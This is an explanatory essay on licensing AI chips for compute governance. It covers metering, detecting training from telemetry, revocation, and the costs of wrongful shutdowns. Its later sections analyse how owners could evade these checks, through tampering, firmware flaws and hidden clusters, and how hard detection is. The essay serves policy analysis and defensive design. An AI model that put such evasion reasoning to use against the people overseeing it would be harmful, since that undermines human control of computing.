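Lawmakers have defined large training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use. Executive Order 14110, in force in the United States from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵. A single chip would take thousands of years to reach the American threshold, so an authorizer learns very little about large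 training runs from licensing one chip.

### Licenses, meters and throttling

Kulp and colleagues at RAND divided chip licensing into three components, which O'Gara and colleagues also use. The license sets how much work the chip may do, a meter measures the work, and the chip throttles itself when the allowance runs out.

In Petrie's 2024 design, the meter counts clock cycles and throttling stops the chip completely. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a chip could instead restrict just one ability, such as moving data to and from memory. The RAND version cuts performance to 1 percent, so a cluster of 100,000 chips would do at most the work of 1,000.

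The choice of meter determines what the license limits:

| Meter | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles | How long the chip has run | How much calculating it did in that time |
| Arithmetic operations | How many calculations the chip has done | Which model they went into |
| Energy | How much electricity the chip has used | What kind of work it did, and how efficiently |
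| Utilization | How busy the chip is | The total amount of work |

Petrie chose clock cycles partly because every AI chip can count them and because running time is a simple basis for regulation. The design only had to turn chips on or off, so it did not need a finer measure. But a chip's clock keeps running while the chip waits for data. An H100 that used up the example license of 10¹⁵ cycles might have done 5.8×10²⁰ operations or almost none.

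Counting operations comes closest to how laws define a large training run, and Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer it as the main trigger for a limit. They think measures of memory traffic and of data sent between chips would be useful in closer investigations, but are too complex and variable to set a clear threshold. However, a simple count of operations doesn't distinguish calculations with long, precise numbers from those with shorter numbers, which chips process faster.

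Energy is easy to measure, and data centers already meter it. But as Ansari points out, power use alone does not show whether a data center is training AI or doing other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modeling. Newer chips also tend to do more calculations with the same electricity, so a limit set in kilowatt-hours would allow more computation with each generation.

Utilization can mean two things. Nvidia's monitoring tools report the share of time in which the chip was running any program. Engineers who train large models often mean the share of the chip's maximum arithmetic speed that they achieve. A chip can be busy all the time and still reach only 40 percent of its maximum speed, because it spends much of the time waiting for data from its memory or from other chips. Either percentage must be combined with the running time to give a total, and only the second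 can be converted into operations.

According to Ansari, the H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and data sent between chips. Engineers use them to find faults and improve performance, and O'Gara and colleagues note that the user can reset them. A license would need meters that the owner could not reset. Ansari says on-chip metering of operations still needs research and development, and cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely enough.

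### How many licenses a training run would use

The number of licenses in a large training run follows from the speed of the chips. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. If it achieves 40 percent of that speed, its daily output is:

989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations

Dividing 10²⁶ by this figure gives about 2.9 million chip-days, equivalent to 100,000 chips running for 29 days or about 8,000 chips running for a year.

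Petrie's example license lasts 6.8 days at 1.7 GHz, so the run on 100,000 chips would use up about 430,000 licenses. The authorizer would have to issue 500,000 license files, because each chip would finish four licenses and start a fifth.

These figures assume that the chips are all H100s, run without interruption, and work on only one model. The 40 percent is also an assumption, and the total depends heavily on it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) assumes that H100s run at full speed, which would lower the total to about 1.2 million chip-days. Faster chips would reduce the number of licenses needed, while restarts would increase it by wasting part of some licenses.

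None of the 430,000 licenses identifies the training run, because a license does not specify the project or the other chips involved. The authorizer would receive a license request from each of the 100,000 chips about once a week. It would receive the same requests if the owner were training ten smaller models, or using the chips only to answer questions from the public.

An authorizer could still use licenses to ration computing. Even at full speed, H100s would need about 170,000 of the example licenses to complete 10²⁶ operations, so an owner with fewer could not finish the run on licensed H100s. But 170,000 licenses would keep only about 3,200 H100s running for a year, so the ration would restrict any company with a few thousand chips, whatever it used them for. Limiting total computing is a crude substitute for limiting training because it also limits the services that people use every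 day.

### Training a model and serving its users

An on/off license cannot separate training from serving because both use the same circuits. To serve a user, chips run the user's request forward through the model to produce an answer. To train the model, they run examples forward in much the same way, work backward to calculate how the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) should change, and then update the weights.

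Rahman and Tajdari (2026) report in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that the backward step of training takes about twice as many operations as the forward step. Training on an example therefore takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as processing the same material for a user. A meter that only adds up operations cannot distinguish the two, because a chip that processed three times as much material for users would reach the same total.

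The pattern of a chip's activity over time reveals more than the total. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. A program that learned from these recordings could tell training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy, without access to the model or its data. It was less accurate on some kinds of training that the researchers had deliberately disguised. The method also assumes that the owner cannot falsify the readings, and preventing that would require new protections in the hardware. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that current GPUs provide few readings an outsider can trust.

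A regulator could avoid relying on the chip's own readings by measuring from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 AI models and 25 other workloads. Their program used the current alone to separate training, serving and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The weight update was especially easy to recognize because the chip draws less power while it waits on memory. Such a probe needs physical access to the hardware, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect the regulator would probably have to monitor it on site.

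In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained a detector only on work the operator had declared. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the short stretches of prohibited training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but if every chip in a 100,000-chip cluster produced false alarms that often, inspectors would receive about 11,000 an hour.

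These experiments make it plausible that a regulator could detect whether a chip is training a model. However, they involved one to eight GPUs at a time, and detecting training on one chip does not reveal how many other chips are training the same model. To refuse renewals based on such findings, the authorizer would need a separate monitoring system and a rule for when to do so.

### Owners and tenants

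Many companies that train AI models rent their chips from cloud providers. A chip license identifies the chip, and the authorizer can find out who owns it, but neither the license nor the meter shows which customer's program is running on it.

This gap is now a political issue. In his opening statement on December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely "in places like Singapore, Malaysia, and Thailand" to speed up their work on AI models (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott did not give details of the reports in that statement. For example, a cloud company in Malaysia could buy chips lawfully, keep them where it said it would, and rent them over the internet to a developer in China.

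The chip would pass a license check because its device ID would match and its owner would be the approved one, so the authorizer would have no reason to refuse the next license. Even a location check would only confirm that the chip was in Malaysia.

The authorizer could renew a license only if the cloud company checks its customers. Ansari describes "know your customer" rules, adapted from banking, under which providers verify who a customer is, who ultimately owns the business and what it wants the chips for. Executive Order 14110 required American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. These checks are technically simple for one company, but a customer that one provider turns away can go to another or divide its work among several.

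Withholding chip licenses would be a clumsy way to cut off one cloud customer, because it would stop every customer using those chips. The cloud company can instead close the customer's account, as providers already do when customers break their rules. The company is also better placed than an outside regulator to watch for training, because it controls the underlying machine, while a customer normally controls only its own software. Chip licensing would mainly let the authorizer pressure cloud companies that did not enforce the rules.

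### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already restricted one kind of work on GPUs for commercial reasons. In 2021, it limited how fast some of its gaming GPUs could mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency whose miners earned coins by having their computers repeat a particular calculation. These GPUs slowed down when they detected mining but ran games at full speed. Miners had been buying up GPUs that Nvidia wanted to sell to gamers.

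Shavit cites the limit as an earlier use of firmware to enforce a rule on GPUs. The firmware had to detect what the chip was doing, which a license check does not have to do.

The same year, Nvidia accidentally lifted the limit in one of its own driver releases. (A driver is the software that an operating system uses to control a device.) Owners who installed this genuine Nvidia software did not have to break any protection. A restriction on AI training would be just as exposed to mistakes by the chip maker, which is one reason Petrie recommends testing each firmware version thoroughly before release.

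Mining was also easier to target than AI training. Ethereum miners all had to perform the same calculation, or the network would not have accepted their results. AI developers have no such constraint and change their training methods often, so a chip maker would have to keep revising its definition of training. The mining limit shows that a vendor can slow down a chosen workload on GPUs it has sold, but it is weak evidence that a vendor could do so reliably for AI training.

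### Approving a particular run

Some researchers have proposed requiring permission for the training run itself. The most detailed version uses flexHEG, the design with a separate secure processor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes this "guarantee processor" as sharing a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and handling everything that goes in or out. The processor could require a license only for certain actions, such as training above a set size, or refuse to start a large run unless an authorizer had signed an approval for that specific run. The rules could also require signatures from several governments.

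To enforce a limit on training compute, the guarantee processors would have to count operations across many chips. Chips constantly exchange partial results during training, and each chip's guarantee processor would attach a signed receipt to every result it sent, recording how many operations had gone into it. The receiving chip's processor would check the receipt, add its own chip's operations and pass on the new total. It would block any step that would take the model over the limit.

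Simply adding the receipts together would count some work twice. Suppose chip A does five units of work and sends its result to chips B and C, which each do one more. The receipts from B and C both show six. A fourth chip that combined their results and added the two receipts would get 12, although A, B and C did only seven units in total. The receipts therefore have to record where the operations came from, so that A's five units count only once.

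The receipts could also help a data center prove that it had not carried out a secret training run, by showing that its recorded jobs accounted for all the computing its chips could do. The processors could produce a short signed statement confirming this without disclosing the details of any job.

Under the proposal, authorities could also sign common models and other routine workloads as safe, and chips could run those without an operating license. Small clusters could be exempt too. Owners would then need a license mainly to develop new models, which fits the purpose of a training rule much better than licensing every hour of a chip's operation.

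However, the processor would monitor only the computation. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that it could not show who really benefits from the work, so the customer in China would still be hard to identify. It also could not control how people used a model once they had moved it to ordinary chips.

They describe these mechanisms as "rough sketches" and are not sure that all of them would be practical. Their companion report on how to build the technology, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), argues that the technology should be ready to deploy by 2027 to be most useful. In April 2026 Ansari still classed flexHEG as needing research and development, and gave a lower rating, speculative, to requiring several parties to approve a training run, because nobody had built a prototype. The early flexHEG demonstration of November 2024 is therefore little evidence that approving each training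 run this way would work.

### Limiting how chips connect

Large training runs need chips that can exchange data very quickly. A regulator could therefore limit the size of a run by limiting how many chips can communicate at high speed, without needing to know what they are computing.

Kulp and colleagues called one version of this a "fixed set". The manufacturer would assemble a pod of chips that could exchange data at full speed with one another but only slowly with anything outside. A related proposal, which grew out of a Commerce Department request for comment, would keep outside connections below 1 gigabyte a second. A pod of 1,000 H100s working at the speed assumed above would need about eight years to complete 10²⁶ operations. It could still serve users, because their questions and answers involve little data.

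O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap. Each chip would have a cryptographic identity and would exchange data only with chips it recognized, up to a maximum number that an authorizer could raise or lower. This would be more flexible than a fixed set of chips, where even replacing a broken one is a problem. But the chips would need a secure way to verify one another's identities. The H100 can encrypt its connection to the rest of the computer but probably lacks the circuits to encrypt its fastest links to other GPUs.

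Engineers are also learning to train models over slower connections. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on chips spread across continents, over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by frontier standards, but they suggest that a limit on connections between chips would become less effective over time. O'Gara and colleagues expect distributed training to weaken chip licensing less, because every chip needs a license wherever it is.

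According to Ansari, nobody has published an analysis of which connection speed would prevent frontier training without harming scientific computing. The survey rates limits built into chips as speculative. It rates limits on cluster size imposed through outside equipment as more feasible, requiring engineering but no fundamental research.

### Checking training records

Shavit's 2023 paper was an early attempt to work out how governments could check training runs after the fact. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory and record the snapshot's hash. Developers would have to keep records of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector could select chips at random, read the stored hashes, and ask the developer to show which training run had produced each snapshot.

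The scheme is attractive because inspectors can detect a whole training run from a single chip. In one of Shavit's examples, a developer owns 100,000 H100s and secretly uses about 4,000 of them for a year to train a model with 1.27×10²⁶ operations. Each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, so a chip in the secret run has a 95 percent chance of saving at least one in any 30-day period. A chip picked at random from all 100,000 therefore has just under a 4 percent chance of holding evidence. If inspectors make 60 random picks spread over the year, they have about a 90 percent chance of finding evidence.

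The inspectors would also have to know about all of the developer's chips, so Shavit's plan includes tracking chips from the factory onward. The plan would rely on developers being afraid of getting caught and, unlike a license, would not stop a run in progress.

The hardest part is checking that the records are genuine. Repeating the whole training run would take as much computing as the original, and it would not produce exactly the same weights because of small differences in how hardware behaves. Developers would also refuse to hand over their data and models. Shavit presented the paper as a high-level design with open problems. Three years later, Ansari still listed proof of training as needing research and development, but considered physical inspection of data centers already possible.

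*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more hopeful about the wider task of verifying rules on AI in data centers, which it judges possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. One scheme it describes would need special verification hardware in data centers and a separate data center that all sides had verified, where they could run checks without exposing private information.

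Shavit also had no reliable way to identify the chips that needed to save snapshots because they were training models. Until researchers found one, some chips would have to be exempt, and inspectors could verify only the chips that a developer let them monitor. The 2026 experiments with power and other readings address this problem, but nobody has yet shown that their methods work across a cluster large enough to train a frontier model.

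## Revocation, renewal periods and wrongful shutdowns

If an inspector discovers a secret training run, or finds that licensed chips are missing from their rack, the discovery is of little use unless the authorizer can stop the chips. Revocation means ending permission already given, either by sending a cancellation or by refusing to renew the license and waiting for it to run out.

Microsoft 365 uses both methods. If an employer withdraws a license, the cancellation takes effect on an online computer at its next daily check and on an offline computer when the 30-day limit runs out.

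Cancellation suits AI chips poorly because, as Petrie pointed out in a 2025 paper, an "off" signal may never reach a chip that is hidden and disconnected. Even if the authorizer knows where a chip is, the owner can block a message telling it to stop. Petrie and colleagues conclude that expiry is the only reliable remote off-switch. A cancellation would work if the owner passed it on, but an owner willing to do that would probably also stop when asked.

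Petrie calls the arrangement a "deadman's switch", like the pedal that a train driver has to keep pressing for the train to move. Its drawback is that a chip stops whenever it runs out of licenses, whether the authorizer refused its owner a new one, the authorizer's server crashed, or a construction crew cut a cable.

### How long a chip can run after renewals stop

Suppose that each license allows a running time L, and that the owner keeps k unused licenses in reserve besides the one in use. If the authorizer stops renewing, the chip uses up whatever is left of its current license, which could be anything from almost nothing to L, and then the k licenses in reserve. Therefore:

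kL ≤ running time left ≤ (k + 1)L

An authorizer trying to stop a smuggler has to plan for the longest time a chip could keep running without renewal. An honest owner caught in an outage faces the same range of running times but can count only on the shortest.

| Length of license | Licenses in reserve | Running time left | Most that 100,000 H100s could compute in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0 | 0 to 1 day | 3.4×10²⁴ operations |
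| 6.8 days | 2 | 13.6 to 20.4 days | 7.0×10²⁵ operations |
| 30 days | 2 | 60 to 90 days | 3.1×10²⁶ operations |

The last column assumes, as before, that the chips achieve 40 percent of their maximum speed. With daily licenses and no reserve, the owner of such a cluster could do only about 3 percent of a 10²⁶-operation training run after the authorizer refused to renew. With 30-day licenses and two in reserve, the owner could start and finish three runs of that size, one after another, after the refusal.

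Daily licenses with no reserve would be very hard on honest owners, because a chip would stop whenever its next license arrived even a few minutes late.

How much delay the authorizer can accept depends on its aim. If a smuggled chip would otherwise work for five years, 90 days is about 5 percent of its useful life, so even licenses that long would make smuggling much less worthwhile. In 90 days, the 2,400 chips in the Malaysian case could do about 7 percent of a 10²⁶-operation run. But a regulator that wanted to halt training because a new AI system had proved dangerous might find a 90-day wait far too long.

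*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) suggests choosing the number of licenses per chip to limit the burden on owners while still allowing an emergency halt, but gives no figure. Each license states its own allowance, so the authorizer could give a well-known cloud company a month at a time and a new reseller only a few days. In the flexHEG design, a chip would also have to install updated firmware at regular intervals, such as every three months, or stop working. Petrie and colleagues would let the authorities adjust that interval as circumstances changed.

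Several short licenses serve an honest owner better than one long license that lets a chip run for the same maximum time after renewals stop. A single six-day license and six one-day licenses both allow at most six days. But when an outage begins, an owner with the single license may have only minutes left, while an owner with six always has at least five days. The owner with six also loses less when a chip restarts and discards the rest of its current license.

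The disadvantage of short licenses is that they fill up the chip's record of used licenses sooner. Petrie's 2025 paper allows about 2,000 bits for five years of daily licenses, probably far more than existing chips have to spare.

The formula counts running time, which may differ from calendar time. In the 2024 design, a chip that is switched off keeps its unused licenses, so an owner could save 90 days of running time and use it a year later. In the 2025 design, a chip needs a new license after every restart, so a power cut forfeits any time left on the old one. If a storm cut both the electricity and the internet connection, the chips could stay idle even after the electricity came back.

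### Stockpiling

To work out how long a chip could keep running after renewals stop, an authorizer needs to know how many licenses the owner has saved. Suppose an owner receives two 30-day licenses a month for a chip that uses only one. After a year, the owner would have 12 spare licenses, enough to run the chip for almost another year without renewals.

Petrie's remedy, requiring proof that a chip has used its earlier licenses, would cap the reserve. For example, the authorizer could issue three licenses at the start and replace each one only after receiving a signed report that the chip had used it up. The chip would then never hold more than three licenses, including the one in use, so it could run for at most 3L after a refusal.

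This remedy requires chips that can report their license use in a way the owner cannot falsify. Petrie rates that feature as medium importance, below secure boot and secure memory. The remedy would also make the offline exchange more cumbersome, because an isolated data center would have to send out signed reports from its chips as well as bring in licenses.

A large reserve would not prove that an owner planned to defy the authorizer. Honest owners would also want one in case the authorizer made a mistake or a legal dispute interrupted renewals, both of which have happened to software customers.

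### The Windows validation failure of 2007

In August 2007, Microsoft's servers marked some customers' genuine copies of Windows as not genuine. The fault was in Windows Genuine Advantage, which checked for pirated copies of Windows XP and Vista. It affected both activation and validation, a separate check on copies already in use.

According to Microsoft's *So what happened?*, staff accidentally sent unfinished code to the live servers. Those servers had not yet received an upgrade to their product-key encryption and decryption, so they rejected valid requests. Engineers rolled back the change and fixed activation in less than 30 minutes. They expected the rollback to fix validation too, but it didn't, and Microsoft lacked the monitoring to notice.

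Windows validation failed for nearly 20 hours, from about 3:30 p.m. Pacific time on a Friday until about 11:15 a.m. on Saturday. Microsoft's *Windows Genuine Advantage (WGA)* (2007) reports that fewer than 12,000 computers were affected worldwide. Each showed a message that its copy of Windows was not genuine and lost some features, including the Aero visual effects and optional updates. Windows Defender, the built-in security program, still detected all threats but removed only severe ones. The computers otherwise kept working and could still receive security updates. Repairing the servers did not clear the message, so owners had to validate their copies again on a Microsoft website.

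Computerworld's *Microsoft blames WGA meltdown on human error* (2007) reported that Microsoft objected to the word "outage" because the servers had never gone offline. Microsoft had designed its license-checking system to treat every copy as genuine if the servers were unavailable, so a complete breakdown would have harmed customers less than the servers' incorrect responses did.

Customers also had trouble finding out what had happened. A support employee mistakenly told at least one customer that the problem would last until Tuesday. In a comment on Microsoft's explanation, a software consultant in Germany said he had blamed his son and his daughter's friend for stealing his license key, then spent two hours on the phone and online trying to fix the fault.

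### Sanctions and suspended accounts

Adobe planned a much wider shutdown in 2019. In early October, it announced that it would deactivate all accounts in Venezuela on October 28 to comply with Executive Order 13884, a US sanctions order. Engadget's *Adobe is blocking Venezuelan users to comply with US Executive Order (update)* (2019) reported that the ban covered free and paid accounts. Adobe said the order also prevented it from giving refunds. But the order blocked the property of Venezuela's government, and it was unclear why Adobe thought it also had to cut off private individuals.

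By October 29, the US government had given Adobe legal permission to continue, according to Engadget (2019). Adobe told customers who had lost access that it would restore their services within a week, and gave subscribers 90 free days. Customers with enterprise licenses kept their access. Adobe did not state in its notice how many people it had cut off before the reversal.

In July 2025, Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company in which Russia's Rosneft owns 49.13 percent. Nayara has about 8 percent of India's refining capacity and 7 percent of its fuel stations, according to S&P Global. The European Union sanctioned the company on July 18, and Microsoft stopped serving it on July 22, sources told Business Recorder. Employees lost access to Outlook email and Teams. Nayara said it had fully paid for its licenses and that Microsoft had given it no notice, consultation or recourse.

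Nayara switched to an Indian email provider, Rediff, and asked the Delhi High Court to order Microsoft to restore its services. The court issued a notice to Microsoft on July 28. By July 30, about eight days after the suspension, Microsoft had restored all the services. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) quotes Microsoft as saying that it was in talks with the European Union about "service continuity". Nayara also had to scale back its refinery operations during this period, but this was because it lacked fuel storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts, not because it had lost its email.

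The court never decided whether Microsoft had been entitled to act. According to *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* (Thyagarajan, 2025), the judge let Nayara withdraw its petition because the services were already back, and left it free to return to court if the problem recurred. Nayara nevertheless said afterward that the court had disposed of the case in its favor (WorldECR, 2025).

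Christakis (2025), in *When Governments Pull the Plug*, found no public evidence that the European Union ordered Microsoft to suspend or restore service to Nayara. Under EU guidance, services can count as "economic resources", which companies under EU jurisdiction may not provide to anyone on the sanctions list. Christakis thinks Microsoft probably suspended service as a precaution while it worked out what the law allowed, and sees the same pattern in Adobe's case.

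These cases show that vendors do not always err on the side of the customer. Microsoft could be lenient with people who copied Windows because it risked only the price of a license. Under sanctions, a vendor that serves the wrong customer may break the law, so it has reason to cut off doubtful customers before investigating. An authorizer that issued chip licenses to enforce export controls would be under similar pressure.

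### Mistakes that stop a chip

Chip licenses could not use the safeguard Microsoft had built into its validation system in 2007, which treated no response from the server as approval. A smuggler could keep such a chip running forever by leaving it disconnected. The authorizer would therefore have to rely on the reserve of unused licenses to protect honest owners from its own failures.

The consequences of a mistake would also be more serious. Windows computers that failed validation lost some conveniences, but in Petrie's designs a chip without a license does no computing at all. For example, a hospital might use an AI service to pick out urgent scans, and that service might run on a cloud company's chips in another country. If the authorizer wrongly refused to renew the cloud company's licenses, the hospital would lose the service. The hospital might never have heard of the authorizer, and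 the authorizer might not know that a hospital depended on those chips.

A wrongful refusal could also interrupt a training run that had been going for months. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they could usually resume from the latest copy, and the main loss would be time. If 100,000 chips cost $2 an hour each to rent, one idle day would waste $4.8 million. Refusing only some of the chips could hold up the rest, because chips training the same model have to exchange results constantly.

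Some failures can be permanent even if the original decision was lawful or is later reversed. Christakis describes Amsterdam Trade Bank, a Dutch bank whose Russian parent came under American and British sanctions in 2022. Other banks blocked its accounts, and many of its digital service providers said they could no longer support it. It went bankrupt that April although it was solvent.

Petrie (2025) acknowledges that flaws in the checking circuits could block legitimate use, and expects chip makers to control this risk with the methods they already use for other circuits. Each checking circuit would stop a small part of the chip's work when its allowance ran out, which could make the whole computation go wrong. A wrong answer would be worse for a hospital than no answer, so the chip would also need to warn its operator and stop cleanly before any errors occurred.

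### Keeping licensed chips running

Petrie proposes licenses that last long enough, for example several days, for an owner who loses the connection to restore contact some other way. The owner could use a satellite link or physically carry the requests and licenses on a storage device. These backups would help if the internet failed, but not if the authorizer's own systems could not sign licenses or the authorizer had wrongly decided to refuse.

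Requiring several signatures could create another kind of delay. Some proposals require several parties to approve a training run, and Ansari lists as an open question what to do when one of them does not respond. If every party had to sign each chip license, one government could stop the chips by not responding.

Slowing a chip down is less drastic than halting it. The RAND version leaves 1 percent of the chip's performance, which might be enough for an operator to find out what is wrong and save unfinished work. It would be of little use to the hospital, because an answer that normally takes two seconds could take more than three minutes. A slowdown that severe would still limit training effectively. A milder one would do less harm to people relying on a service but leave a smuggler with more computing power.

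The flexHEG proposal is more promising for the hospital. Petrie and colleagues describe a "baseline ruleset" under which the exemptions for small clusters and approved models would still apply after a chip's operating license expired. If the authorities had approved the hospital's model in advance, the cloud company could keep the service running but could not use the same chips for a large training run.

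Petrie and colleagues compare the baseline ruleset to a bill of rights, because it would limit what the authorizer could take away. But owners would have little reason to install a stricter version later, so the authorities could not reliably fix a loophole in it. They might also discover that a model they had permanently approved was dangerous. The ruleset would therefore have to be right the first time. It also depends on hardware that is still at the research stage.

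### Challenging a refusal

The main chip-licensing proposals offer little help to an owner who thinks a refusal is wrong. Petrie's 2025 paper treats how authorizers make decisions as outside its scope. The 2024 paper describes how to apply for licenses, but not how to contest a refusal. CNAS's summary of the operating-license idea gives examples of reasons to withhold a license, such as the owner having obtained the chip in violation of export controls, but does not describe an appeal. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring several governments to sign licenses so that they can hold one another to account. That might keep a government from abusing its power, but it would not give a chip's owner anyone to complain to.

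Nayara could go to a court in its own country because it had a contract with Microsoft, which has an Indian subsidiary. For an AI chip in India, the authorizer might be a government agency in Washington. If that agency refused to issue a license, an Indian court would have little power over it. Ordering the chip's seller to step in would not help, because the chip would accept only a license signed with the authorizer's key.

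Christakis argues that democratic countries should agree on common rules for sanctions that affect digital services, with basic due process and protection for essential services. Similar rules for chip licenses would have to work quickly, because an owner with 6.8-day licenses and two in reserve would have 13.6 to 20.4 days to win an appeal before the chips stopped. That would have been long enough for Nayara, which got its services back in about eight days, but many legal disputes take months.

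The authorizer could issue short licenses while it considered an appeal, so that an honest owner's chips would keep running. But a smuggler could also appeal, and keep chips running until the authorizer decided the case. The authorizer could limit this by setting a deadline for its decision, or by issuing short licenses only to owners who let inspectors see the chips.

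## What changes when the owner controls the hardware

Renewals, refusals and appeals matter only if a chip stops when its license runs out. The owner keeps the chip in a building that the authorizer may never enter, and may have years to look for a way to run it without a license. Software vendors have faced the same problem for decades, and have learned to tolerate it but have not solved it.

### A check on the user's own machine

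Most computer security protects a machine's owner from outsiders, whereas a license check protects a vendor from the owner. Security researchers call such an owner the "man at the end", as opposed to the "man in the middle", who intercepts messages between two other people.

Digital signatures stop a man-in-the-middle attacker from altering a license, but they do much less against a man-at-the-end attacker, who controls the computer on which the program checks the signature.

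*Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (De Sutter, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2023) explains why vendors cannot close this gap completely. Someone who controls the machine can watch a program while it runs and change it. An attacker with enough time and money will always defeat the protections now in practical use. Vendors therefore try to make attacks unprofitable. They disguise how a program works so that it takes longer to understand, or they distribute differing copies so that a method that works on one is less useful on the rest.

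It is hard to tell how well these defenses work. Cryptography rests on exact mathematical definitions, but De Sutter and colleagues found no generally accepted way to measure the strength of disguised software. Of the 571 papers they reviewed, only seven both introduced a new technique and tested how attackers might adapt to it. A license check may remain unbroken because it is strong, or because nobody has had a good reason to attack it. The same doubt applies to Intel On Demand, which may have had few users.

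### When one person breaks the check

*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two Microsoft colleagues, considers what happens after someone breaks copy protection. It assumes that a few users, perhaps experts, will always manage to get a copyable version of anything sold to the mass market. Everyone else can then get it from them through the "darknet", a term the paper uses more broadly than most people do today, for all the ways people share digital files, from file-sharing networks to discs passed between friends. A vendor's protection therefore has to withstand its most skilled customer, since the others can use that customer's copy.

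The paper's test for a protection system is whether it is "break once, break everywhere", meaning that what someone learns by breaking one copy works on all the others. DVD encryption had this weakness. After programmers worked out how to remove the encryption, the code spread on websites and even T-shirts, although American law made it a crime to develop such tools.

Biddle and colleagues thought tying a program to one computer should be easier than protecting a song. The program only has to resist alteration, whereas a music player also has to protect secret data. Tying a program to a computer works only if the computer's identity is hard to imitate and the checking code is hard to change. Even so, they observed that people had broken every software copy-protection system deployed up to then.

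Vendors kept selling software anyway. According to the paper, business customers mostly try to stay within the law and check their own networks for illegal copies, so the threat is greatest for products sold to consumers. Stronger protection can also reduce a vendor's sales, because it makes the paid version less convenient than the pirated one. Some programs that required a special hardware key lost customers to rivals that didn't. A vendor can profit even if experts can defeat its license check, as long as most customers find it easier to pay.

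### The cost of unlocking many chips

Someone who physically alters a chip unlocks only that chip and must repeat the work on the next one, whereas an altered program can be distributed over the internet to a million people at almost no cost.

If a method costs F to develop and v to apply to each copy, then using it on n copies costs:

F + nv

The average cost per copy can't fall below v, the cost of each additional copy. Software has a v close to zero, so the average falls toward zero as the altered program spreads. A chip's v is higher, which keeps the average from falling that far.

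Suppose a smuggler could develop an unlocking method for $20 million and apply it for $5,000 a chip. Unlocking 10,000 chips would cost $70 million, or $7,000 each. A chip that rents for $2 an hour, as assumed earlier, would earn that back in less than five months, so the license check would be a poor deterrent. If unlocking cost $100,000 a chip, the smuggler would need nearly six years of continuous rental to recover the money, and the chip would probably be obsolete by then.

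This advantage over software depends on where the weakness is. Chips of the same model generally run the same firmware, so a method that exploits a serious flaw in it may work on every chip with that version, which would bring v close to zero again. A license check in firmware can therefore fail the way software does. For this reason, Petrie prioritizes defenses against methods that an attacker could apply cheaply to thousands of chips.

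Biddle and colleagues estimated that copy protection typically lasted for months to years. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a working life of about three years for AI chips, so a check that held for years might cover most of a chip's useful life. Attackers would then have to start again on the next generation of chips if its designers had fixed the old weaknesses. But unlike a software vendor, who can send customers a corrected program, a chipmaker can't correct the circuits in chips it has already sold.

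### Known buyers and hidden chips

An authorizer would also know far more about chip owners than a software vendor knows about its customers. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a count by the research group Epoch AI, which found 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. A large company has a reputation and bank accounts to protect, employees who might report it, and a desire to buy the next generation of chips. Few such companies would risk all this to avoid a license they could get by asking.

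Large clusters are also hard to hide. According to the same paper, satellites can reliably find data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. An inspector can then visit, count the chips and look for signs of alteration.

Epoch could not trace the other 4.5 million chips to particular companies. It attributed about 1.1 million to China as a whole. The rest belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners, with somewhere between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips in the unknown group. The 2,400 chips in the Malaysian smuggling case would fit in a site much smaller than satellites can reliably detect.

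A government most needs a chip's license check where the owner is freest to tamper with the chip. If inspectors can enter a data center, a government with authority over it can have the power cut, so the license check only saves inspectors work. When chips are hidden or in a hostile country, the government depends completely on the check, and the owner can work on the chips undisturbed.

Some of those owners may be states. A software pirate usually risks legal action, but a government can legalize the use of smuggled chips and have its own laboratories work on the chips. O'Gara and colleagues warn that secretly evading the controls could bring great economic or military advantages, so they expect that the protections will need to be unusually reliable.

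A few successes could also do more damage than in software, where 1,000 pirated copies of Windows would hardly affect Microsoft. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 unlocked H100s could complete a 10²⁶-operation training run in about 290 days. Ansari cites an estimate that adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing used to train it. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, 1,000 H100s could do that in about a month.

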